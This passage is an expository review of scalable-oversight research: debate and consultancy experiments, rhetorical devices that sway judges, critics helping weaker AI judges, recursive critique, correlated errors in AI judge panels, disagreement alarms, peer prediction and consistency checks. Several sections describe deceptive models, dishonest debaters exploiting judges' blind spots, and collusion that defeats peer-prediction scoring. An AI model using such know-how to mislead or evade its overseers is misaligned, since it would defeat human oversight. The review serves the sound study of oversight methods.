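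False beliefs can't fully explain the low start, though. More than half of another group of 89 people had false beliefs, but that group began at 50.6%. Bad luck probably contributed too. If 92 people all guessed, there would be more than a one-in-ten chance of a score at least as far from 50% as 41.3%. Some of the 16-point gain may therefore be a recovery from an unlucky start, because people who guess may guess differently the second time.

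This group's final score was 57.6% (53 of 92 people), with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68%. The group improved significantly, but this score was not significantly above the 50% expected by chance.

Two other groups also read a debate and answered on their own before discussing it with others. With them included, the total is 324 people, of whom 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% afterwards, with an interval of about 53% to 64%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because all the questions came from only ten topics. This larger sample is better evidence that debate moved judges from chance to slightly above it, though the gain is 10 points instead of 16. A verdict at this accuracy provides only about 0.02 bits of information.

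Accuracy among the 80 people who questioned a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The consultant changed 16 people's answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, about what one would expect from an advocate who argues for each side equally often. Groups this size are too small to show that a final score of 57.6% is really better than 48.8%. But it is worrying that consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did, without making them more accurate.

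Confidence was more informative after a debate. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. Such a filter could help an overseer who can send the uncertain cases elsewhere.

AI judges responded less predictably. Most had already learned many of the facts, so the experiment mainly tested whether a debate would lead them to abandon right answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. The much smaller Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance.

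### Rhetoric that moves judges

A debater can also win through the way it argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both were told to stick to the story's facts. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and decided who was guilty.

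In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device. Some speeches contained logical fallacies, some used professional-sounding jargon and some were longer. Others used anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to whatever they hear first. Liu and colleagues gave each device to the truthful side in half of the debates that used it and to the other side in the rest, to separate the device's effect from the effect of being right.

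The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If half of all judges would choose a side when neither side used a device, about 59% would choose it when only that side used one, and about 41% when only its opponent did. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant, because only a fraction of the judges saw each device, so designers can't use the experiment to decide which device to worry about.

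Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the device and moved none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore cover only devices that had already swayed an AI judge. Training a model to win debates would select for arguments in much the same way, so this filtering is not necessarily a weakness.

A more serious limitation is that the opponents couldn't respond to the devices. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's as they were in the original debate. An opponent that had read the fallacious version could have pointed out the fallacy, as debate is meant to allow. The experiment therefore measures how much rhetoric moves judges when nobody objects to it.

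Even so, the effect could matter in debates where judges do only slightly better than chance. If the same effect applied in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, and only the dishonest side used such devices, it would eliminate the judges' 8.6-point advantage over chance.

Judges of the detective debates did barely better than chance. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or roughly 52% overall. The gap could come from a strong preference for the first speaker or from differences between the stories. Each story always had the same speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and one pair may just have been easier. Judges in the earlier experiments hadn't read the story either, but they scored over 80%. One plausible reason is that the earlier judges had verified quotes and these judges didn't, though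 the stories, questions and debaters were different too.

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. The 88 who correctly identified the side with the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a device may help people resist it, but people may also be quicker to call a side biased once they have decided against it. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, though they haven't tested whether this would help.

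### When a critic helps a weaker model

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, the judges could see everything. One AI model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. A second copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy comparison, the first model defended its answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than in the earlier experiments because the consultant chose its own answer instead of defending an assigned one.

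Elasky and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer scores badly, even if most answers are correct. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had done any reasoning of their own or only summarised what the other models wrote.

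| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
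| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. The gains came largely from judges accepting wrong answers less often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that this rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often judges rejected correct answers.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The critic's advantage over the judge was only 0.7 points for the last pair in the table and slightly negative for the gpt-oss pair, so these critics could add almost nothing to the judge's own assessment.

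The critics in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, but debate didn't help in two of the pairs, so this gap is not enough on its own. Designers often hope to exploit it, but if checking is also easier than solving for the judge, the critic may have no advantage.

One of the successful cases shows how a critique can turn a hard question into an easy one. The problem was to build a tree, a branching network, with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of all its branches. The proposed program accepted some totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with n points has a total of at least 2n − 1, and gave the example of three points and a total of three. The judge worked out that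 the minimum for three points is five, saw that the program would accept three and rejected the program.

In another case, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently dismissed a correct objection. The program gave the wrong result for an input of zero, and the critic named that input. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero, but the code had no such rule. Tracing a few lines of the program would have confirmed the objection.

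Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first message. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and that message agreed 94 to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. A designer could save money by leaving out the rebuttals when reviewing finished answers, though they may still matter when developers use debate to train models. The critique seems to have helped because it was independent, and not just because it gave the judge more to read. In the programming experiments, adding a second consultant still helped judges less than debate did.

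Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and both conditions failed together in the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge's score without a critic was higher.

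The results also leave open how much the judges contributed. In the successful pairs, judges who had seen a critique scored within 3 points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by accepting its conclusions. They did check the critic's claims, but the experiment gives little reason to think they would catch a critic that was trying to mislead them.

### Critiques of critiques

A judge who can't tell whether a critique is right might get help from a critique of the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed that each further level of critique might be easier to judge than the one before. They compare this to managers who assess their staff's evaluations instead of going through all the details themselves.

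In a test of the idea, 32 university graduates answered multiple-choice questions from difficult Chinese examinations in mathematics and English. They answered some questions without help. For others, they first read two answers written by either the smaller or the larger version of an AI model, Qwen2.5. At the next level, they also read two AI critiques of those answers, and at the level after that, two AI critiques of the critiques. In every case, they had to choose an answer to the question.

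The table shows how often people were right. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of the latest AI outputs they had read, which is what people would have scored by accepting one at random.

| Test and AI model | No help | Two AI answers | Plus two critiques | Plus two critiques of the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
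| Mathematics, larger | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, smaller | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, larger | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

People beat this deference baseline in 10 of the 12 comparisons, although the AI did better than they did when each answered alone. Most of their improvement came from seeing the AI's answers, which raised their average score from 39% to 62%. Adding critiques raised it to about 64%, and adding critiques of those critiques kept it at about that level.

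At the last level, scores fell in three of the four tests, by one, three and two questions out of 64, and rose in the fourth by five. Over all four tests, people got one fewer question right out of 256, so the results are no evidence that the extra level makes judging easier or harder.

A score on 64 questions has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and two such scores must differ by about 17 points for the difference to be statistically significant. None of the changes after people saw the AI's answers is that large. The consistent advantage over the deference baseline is stronger evidence than any single comparison, but it averages only about 4 points.

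Wen and colleagues got clearer improvements when people judged other people's work. On the easier mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for people working alone to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive levels. But much of the gain came from involving more people, since a majority vote among people who only answered the questions reached 86% with about the same effort.

In the tests with AI answers, Wen and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because its outputs on each would all have been alike. But overseers have to worry about an AI that is consistently wrong, since its answers and critiques may all agree on the same mistake.

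Another of their experiments, in which AI models did all the judging, suggests that more levels wouldn't solve this, because a chain of critiques can only pass on a correct objection if some critic makes one. When the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was given two wrong answers, it reached the right one only 1.1% of the time. When it was given two wrong critiques of critiques, it was right 1.3% of the time. With one right and one wrong input, it was right a little over half the time at every level.

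### What the critic and the judge have to do

Suppose again that an AI system writes 1,000 reports and 100 of them are flawed. A critic objects to 80 of the flawed reports, correctly identifying the flaw in each, and to 180 of the 900 sound ones. A judge decides which objections to uphold.

| Judge | Flawed reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | Odds that a flagged report is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
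| Accepts every objection | 80 | 180 | about 1 to 2 |
| Upholds 90% of valid objections and 20% of mistaken ones | 72 | 36 | 2 to 1 |
| Flips a coin for each objection | 40 | 90 | about 1 to 2 |
| Upholds 30% of valid objections and 70% of mistaken ones | 24 | 126 | about 1 to 5 |

A judge who can check objections is very valuable here, even if that judge could not have found any flaws alone. A judge who is at chance on the objections rejects half of the real flaws the critic finds, and the objections that remain are no more reliable than before. The designer would do better to remove this judge and use the critic's objections directly, but would then have to trust the critic.

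So the critic has to find flaws that the judge would miss and make objections that the judge can test, such as an input that breaks a program or a verified quote. A general complaint that the reasoning looks weak is a bad objection, because the judge has to evaluate the whole report again to decide whether the critic is right.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate on a small sample with known answers before relying on it. The designer compares the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone, then reads some debates to see whether the judge checks what the critic claims. It would also make sense to plant some mistaken objections, written as fluently as the valid ones, to see whether the judge can tell them apart.

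## Combining several judges or several models

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and go with the majority. The classic argument for this is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that judges answer a two-option question, that each is right with the same probability, and that their errors are independent. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100% if that probability is above 50%, and falls toward zero if it is below 50%.

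| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |

Before combining judges' votes, a designer has to know whether the judges are right more or less than half the time. The majority of a 101-judge panel would usually be right if each judge is right 55% of the time, and usually wrong if each is right 45% of the time. A test with 100 judgments can't reliably tell these two kinds of judges apart.

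The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct, whatever the judges think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this reliance on facts about correctness the "central philosophical commitment" of such theorems. If experts vote on how relevant one experiment is to another system, and no fact would settle the question, a large majority shows only that most of them share an opinion.

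An average accuracy above 50% isn't enough for voting to help either, because accuracy varies between outputs and voting amplifies the majority's view of each one, right or wrong. Suppose judges are right 85% of the time on 40% of the outputs, but only 35% of the time on the other 60%, where the flaws are better hidden. On average they are right 55% of the time. A panel of 101 would be right on nearly all of the easy outputs and wrong on nearly all of the hard ones, so it would be right only about 40% of the time.

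### How many votes a panel is worth

Judges who tend to be wrong about the same outputs have correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this weakens a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

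Kohli converted the overlap in the models' errors into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. (The same correction reduced 800 clustered judgments to about 230 in the earlier example of a planted-flaw test.) The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

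9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes

The panel can't provide more than 1/φ effective votes, about 2.6 here, however many judges join it. Five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other collections of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a designer would need questions with known answers to find out which model was best.

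Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they looked. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

The obvious fixes for correlated errors did little. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated. Giving more weight to the more accurate models, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's error rates, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

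Ambiguity doesn't seem to fully explain the models' shared errors. Many of the sentence pairs are arguably ambiguous, so models that "erred" together may sometimes have shared a reasonable reading that most annotators didn't. But Kohli also had the nine models compare pairs of AI answers from a benchmark with a fixed answer key, and they were right 92.7% of the time but still worth only 2.0 votes.

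Ten people were worth between 4 and 6 votes by Kohli's estimate. That comparison favours people, because other people's opinions defined the correct answer.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found even less benefit from voting among small models. The judges could see the correct answer when they marked other models' solutions, and the best judge was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers tried all ten possible three-model juries from the top five judges, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

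### Panels that judge debates

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, single judges went from about chance to slightly above it after reading a debate. The researchers also combined people's verdicts into group decisions. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the best results, and accuracy rose significantly from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With simple majority voting, accuracy went from 43.1% to 62.5%.

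Most of this rise came from the debate, not the voting. Individuals in the pooled sample were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so weighted voting added only about 4 points. The percentages are consistent with 47 right decisions out of 72, and 72 decisions are far too few to establish a difference that small. Voting may well have helped a little, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for people who are somewhat better than chance.

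Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy. Groups of two to four talked about the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of AI models. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8% with simple voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting, and panels of seven did no better. The design largely accounts for accuracy near 50%, because Carro and colleagues had instructed each copy to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic, and half of the panels had a majority with the false one. We can therefore infer little from these figures about how an ordinary panel would do.

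In the experiment, panels of three copies of the same model discussed their verdicts. Models in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for models in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, models in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, and group accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A lone model with the right answer abandoned it more often than a lone model with a wrong answer corrected it. Discussion among identical models seems to spread the majority's view, whether or not it is correct.

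The one exception was panels of seven drawn from five different models, each also given a different persona, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. They had scored 61.3% before the debate, so the net gain was only 3 points. It is unclear whether the different models or the different personas caused the gain, and the researchers didn't test voting with mixed panels.

Juries could also protect against debaters who steer towards a judge's blind spots. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed having several people judge each debate. An argument that exploits one juror's blind spot may not work on the others. This helps when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but a jury can amplify biases that its members share.

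Suppose 15 jurors are each right 70% of the time normally and 30% of the time inside a blind spot, and their errors are otherwise independent. If their blind spots differ enough that a dishonest debater can exploit only three of them with any one argument, the majority is still right 85% of the time. If they all share the same blind spot, the majority is right only 5% of the time, compared with 30% for a single juror. Recruiting jurors from different professions or countries might help, but a designer would have to check whether they miss the same planted flaws. Different backgrounds don't guarantee different blind spots, just as the models from different companies can share them.

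### Pooling the flaws that different systems find

In a vote, each judge gives a verdict on the whole output. A designer can instead have each judge list specific flaws, then combine the lists. A judge who finds a real flaw that ten others missed would be outvoted, but the flaw would stay on the combined list.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tried this with AI reviewers. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, either by altering the text or by deleting something important, such as the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The eleven reviewers were nine versions or settings of general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. Another AI model checked which of their comments matched a planted error.

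The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the eleven systems caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't catch additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

This is consistent with Kohli's finding that different models make much the same mistakes, because pooling lists needs much less independence than voting does. A reviewer who finds only one flaw that the others missed improves the combined list, even if their other errors are the same. The systems' errors did overlap: seven out of 100 planted errors escaped all eleven systems, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 if each system had missed errors independently.

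All seven were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and any data they excluded, and no system flagged that any might be missing. Adding more systems of the same sort probably wouldn't remove this shared blind spot, but a checklist of what every paper has to report might.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were duplicates, and some probably identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody knows how many were simply wrong. Systems that made more comments generally caught more errors, and one that objected to every sentence might have caught nearly everything that Litvak altered. (A few of the planted errors may also have been faulty, since Litvak only spot-checked them.)

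Pooling accumulates false alarms as well as correct catches. Suppose five reviewers each catch half of the flawed reports and flag 10% of the sound ones, independently of each other. The table shows the results for the usual 1,000 reports, 100 of them flawed, under different rules for combining the flags.

| Rule for flagging a report | Flawed reports flagged (of 100) | Sound reports flagged (of 900) | Odds that a flagged report is flawed |
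|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 50 | 90 | about 1 to 2 |
| Any of the five objects | 97 | 369 | about 1 to 4 |
| At least two object | 81 | 73 | about 1 to 1 |
| At least three object | 50 | 8 | about 6 to 1 |
| Any of five reviewers at chance (10% of all reports) | 41 | 369 | 1 to 9 |

A majority vote catches no more flaws here than a single reviewer, but it removes nearly all the false alarms. Flagging a report if any reviewer objects catches almost every flaw, but leaves someone with 466 reports to sort through. This works well if the judge can check the objections. Otherwise, it is safer to require two or three reviewers to find the same flaw.

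### What disagreement can prove

If two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. An overseer can know this without understanding the question. If the models agree, they may both be wrong, but their agreement can still be evidence that they are right. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% of the time when they didn't.

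*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm. The overseer sets a minimum standard for the judges, then checks their verdicts against every possible set of right answers. The alarm goes off if there is no set under which all the judges meet the standard.

In one example, two judges review the same ten reports, and nobody knows how many are flawed. The standard is that each judge must be right on more than half of the flawed reports and more than half of the sound ones. Judge A flags seven reports and accepts three, while Judge B flags two and accepts eight.

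Judge A accepted only three reports, so A can have been right on at most three sound ones. If six or more reports were sound, that would be half of them or less, and A would fail. So A meets the standard only if at most five of the ten reports are sound, which means at least five are flawed. Judge B flagged only two reports, so by the same reasoning B meets the standard only if at most three are flawed. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one judge has failed.

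If B had flagged three reports instead of two, the alarm based on these totals would not have gone off, because both judges could have met the standard if five reports were flawed. The overseer can learn more from the same verdicts by comparing them report by report. Suppose B flagged exactly the three reports that A accepted. The judges then disagreed on all ten reports, and exactly one of them was right on each. Their right verdicts add up to ten, so they can't both have been right on more than half the reports.

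If two judges give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree on 30% of outputs, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong 15% of the time or more.

In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel applied the method to 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers, had decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or they were tied. One grader gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel mistakenly concludes that no answer key would make both graders right at least half the time on each of the three kinds of pair. Suppose the first answer was better in 4 pairs, the second was better in 16, and 5 were ties. One grader could then have been right on 3, 10 and 5 of these, and the other on 4, 16 and 3, which meets the standard for both.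 The alarm should therefore not have gone off, even though both graders had fallen short, judging by the votes of other human experts. One was right on only one of the four pairs where the experts preferred the first answer, and the other on only one of the seven ties.

As long as every item has a right answer and the calculation is correct, this alarm never goes off by mistake. But it can miss real failures, such as when judges make the same error, and it can't identify which judge has failed. A designer can therefore use it to show that a panel has fallen below a standard, but not that the panel has met one. The alarm is also a poor test of whether judges are at chance, because two judges who flip coins disagree on about half of all reports, and so do a coin-flipper and a judge who is never wrong.

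### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction also compares answers without knowing which are correct, but it gives each one a score. Researchers who study incentives developed it for settings such as crowdsourcing, where an organiser pays people for reports that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

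Several models, called participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, never has to decide who is right, and it may be much weaker than the participants. It only estimates how likely various answers are:

1. The expert estimates the probability that one participant (the target) would give the answer it gave.
2. The expert reads the answer of another participant (the source) and makes the estimate again.
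3. The source earns a score for how much its answer improved the estimate.
4. The participants swap roles until each has been the source for all the others, and each participant's scores are averaged.

The score in the third step is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% at first and 50% after reading the source's answer. With natural logarithms, the source scores log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the probability falls to 10% instead, the source scores −0.69, and if it doesn't change, the source scores 0.

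An example with yes-or-no questions shows why this rewards honesty. Suppose each answer is equally likely beforehand, and two honest participants agree 80% of the time because both have some information about the truth. The expert accounts for this, so it assigns an 80% probability to a "yes" from the target after reading a "yes" from the source. The source scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, when the two agree and log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, when they disagree. The table shows the source's average score if the target is honest.

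| What the source does | How often it agrees with the target | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 80% | 0.19 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | −0.22 |
| Always gives the opposite of what it believes | 20% | −0.64 |

Qiu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is, no participant can gain by lying while the others are honest. Other stable patterns of behaviour may exist, but none rewards participants more than honesty does.

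### How peer prediction compares with direct judging

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. In their main test of deception, the participants were copies of one model, some told to answer honestly and others to deceive. Small models then either acted as the expert in peer prediction or judged the answers directly. The researchers measured how well the scores predicted which answers were honest.

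Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction kept working when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and its results tended to improve as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source than an expert who could work out the answer alone, so a misleading source damages the weak expert's predictions more and loses more points.

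Deception may be easier to detect when a model has been told to deceive than when it has learned to. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and saw the same trend.

They also taught an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers that scored high in peer prediction over answers that scored low. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. Training on the peer prediction scores restored most of the accuracy that the model had lost, and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

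However, peer prediction is a bad choice when the expert is relatively capable. In another experiment, the researchers used models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters as participants and measured how strongly the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
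| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. All the correlations between score and correctness are low, partly because answers are either right or wrong while scores vary continuously, but the change of sign is hard to dismiss. A designer who has a competent judge should use that judge directly.

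The size of the gap between expert and model doesn't fully explain the results. When the researchers compared honest and deceptive copies question by question, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model higher 80% of the time, which fits the theory. But a 7-billion-parameter expert did just as well with a model about a fifth of its size, and a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model higher only 44% of the time, which is below chance. Before relying on an expert, a designer would have to test it on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

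How well average scores track accuracy also depends on the field. Across subjects within a field, the two correlated strongly in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). The researchers suspect that participants and experts share fewer assumptions outside science. This is discouraging for oversight of fuzzy questions, where human judges most need help.

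### Where the guarantee stops

The assumption that everyone shares the same beliefs is unrealistic for models with different training. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still nearly the best policy if there are enough participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population. The number of each must be at least

(16 × V / ε) × log(V / ε + a / δ)

where V measures how much beliefs vary and how much one answer can reveal about another, ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, a is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With V = 2, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and δ = 5%, the formula asks for about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. The experiments worked with only a handful, so the formula is probably far too cautious, but then the evidence that the method works comes from those experiments and not from the theorem.

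Even the ideal theorem guarantees only that models report what they believe. If two models have learned the same misconception, they give the same wrong answer every time, and each scores at least 0.47 against the other, compared with 0.19 for each of the two honest participants in the example. A third model that answers correctly disagrees with both and loses points. Correlated errors can therefore make a panel's peer-prediction scores misleading, just as they make its votes nearly useless.

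Collusion is a related danger. In the yes-or-no example, suppose every participant gives the opposite of what it believes. They still agree with each other 80% of the time, so each still earns 0.19, and the expert cannot tell that the answers are reversed. The theorem does not rule this out, because it shows only that no participant gains by lying on its own.

In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher against two deceptive participants, and results were mixed against three. The deceptive participants had been instructed to mislead and had no shared story to defend. Copies of a capable model that settled on the same lie would be a harder test, and Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees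 against collusion to future research.

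## Consistency checks on a model's own answers

An overseer who can't tell whether a model's answer is right can often tell whether two of its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds a testing method on this idea. In one of its examples, a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If it gives 40%, at least one forecast is wrong. An overseer who knows how the tournament works can spot this without knowing anything about the teams.

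### Building a check

The overseer first chooses questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't must add up to 1.

The next step is to write many sets of linked questions. Fluri and colleagues paired 175 forecasting questions with their opposites, such as whether women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035, and whether they will hold half or fewer. The overseer asks each question in a separate session, so that the model can't see one answer while giving the other. For an event and its negation, a simple measure of the violation is

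|P(event) + P(negation) − 1|

Finally, the overseer sets a threshold, because a model's answers vary slightly from one run to the next. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation above 0.2 as strong.

People still have to judge whether the relation holds. If two versions of a question differ subtly in meaning, different answers could both be right, so the researchers checked their paraphrases by hand. A judge who does no better than chance at telling whether two questions mean the same thing can't use this check.

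### What a violation proves

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to an event and 0.50 to its negation, and someone treats these numbers as the prices the model would pay for bets. A bettor sells the model a ticket for 0.60 that pays 1 if the event happens, and another for 0.50 that pays 1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects 1.10, pays out 1 on exactly one of the tickets, and keeps 0.10 whatever happens.

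This is a Dutch book, which *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) defines as a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though each bet looks fair at the stated probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when they could all come from one probability distribution. The gap also gives a minimum size for the model's errors. Whatever the correct probability is, the errors in 0.60 and 0.50 add up to at least 0.10, so at least one answer is off by 0.05 or more.

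Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that a report is flawed and 0.10 that it is sound, when the report is in fact sound. The model is badly wrong, but it passes the check because its probabilities add up to 1, so no bettor can guarantee a profit against it. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a model's answers are true, although a violation does prove that there is an error somewhere. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a model could pass several checks by answering 50% to every question.

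Paleka and colleagues also changed how the violation is measured. The simple measure treats 0.60 and 0.50 as no worse than 0.89 and 0.01, which miss a total of 1 by the same amount. But probabilities near 0 or 1 are strong claims, so small changes to them matter more. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, their measure is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The score is the profit a bettor can guarantee in a market that adjusts its prices as people trade. The first pair scores about 0.01, the threshold the researchers chose, and the second about 0.06.

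### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues started with chess, where programs play far better than people. Nobody can say whether a program has evaluated a difficult position correctly, but a beginner can see that making the only legal move can't change who is winning. Rotating the board can't change it either, if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible.

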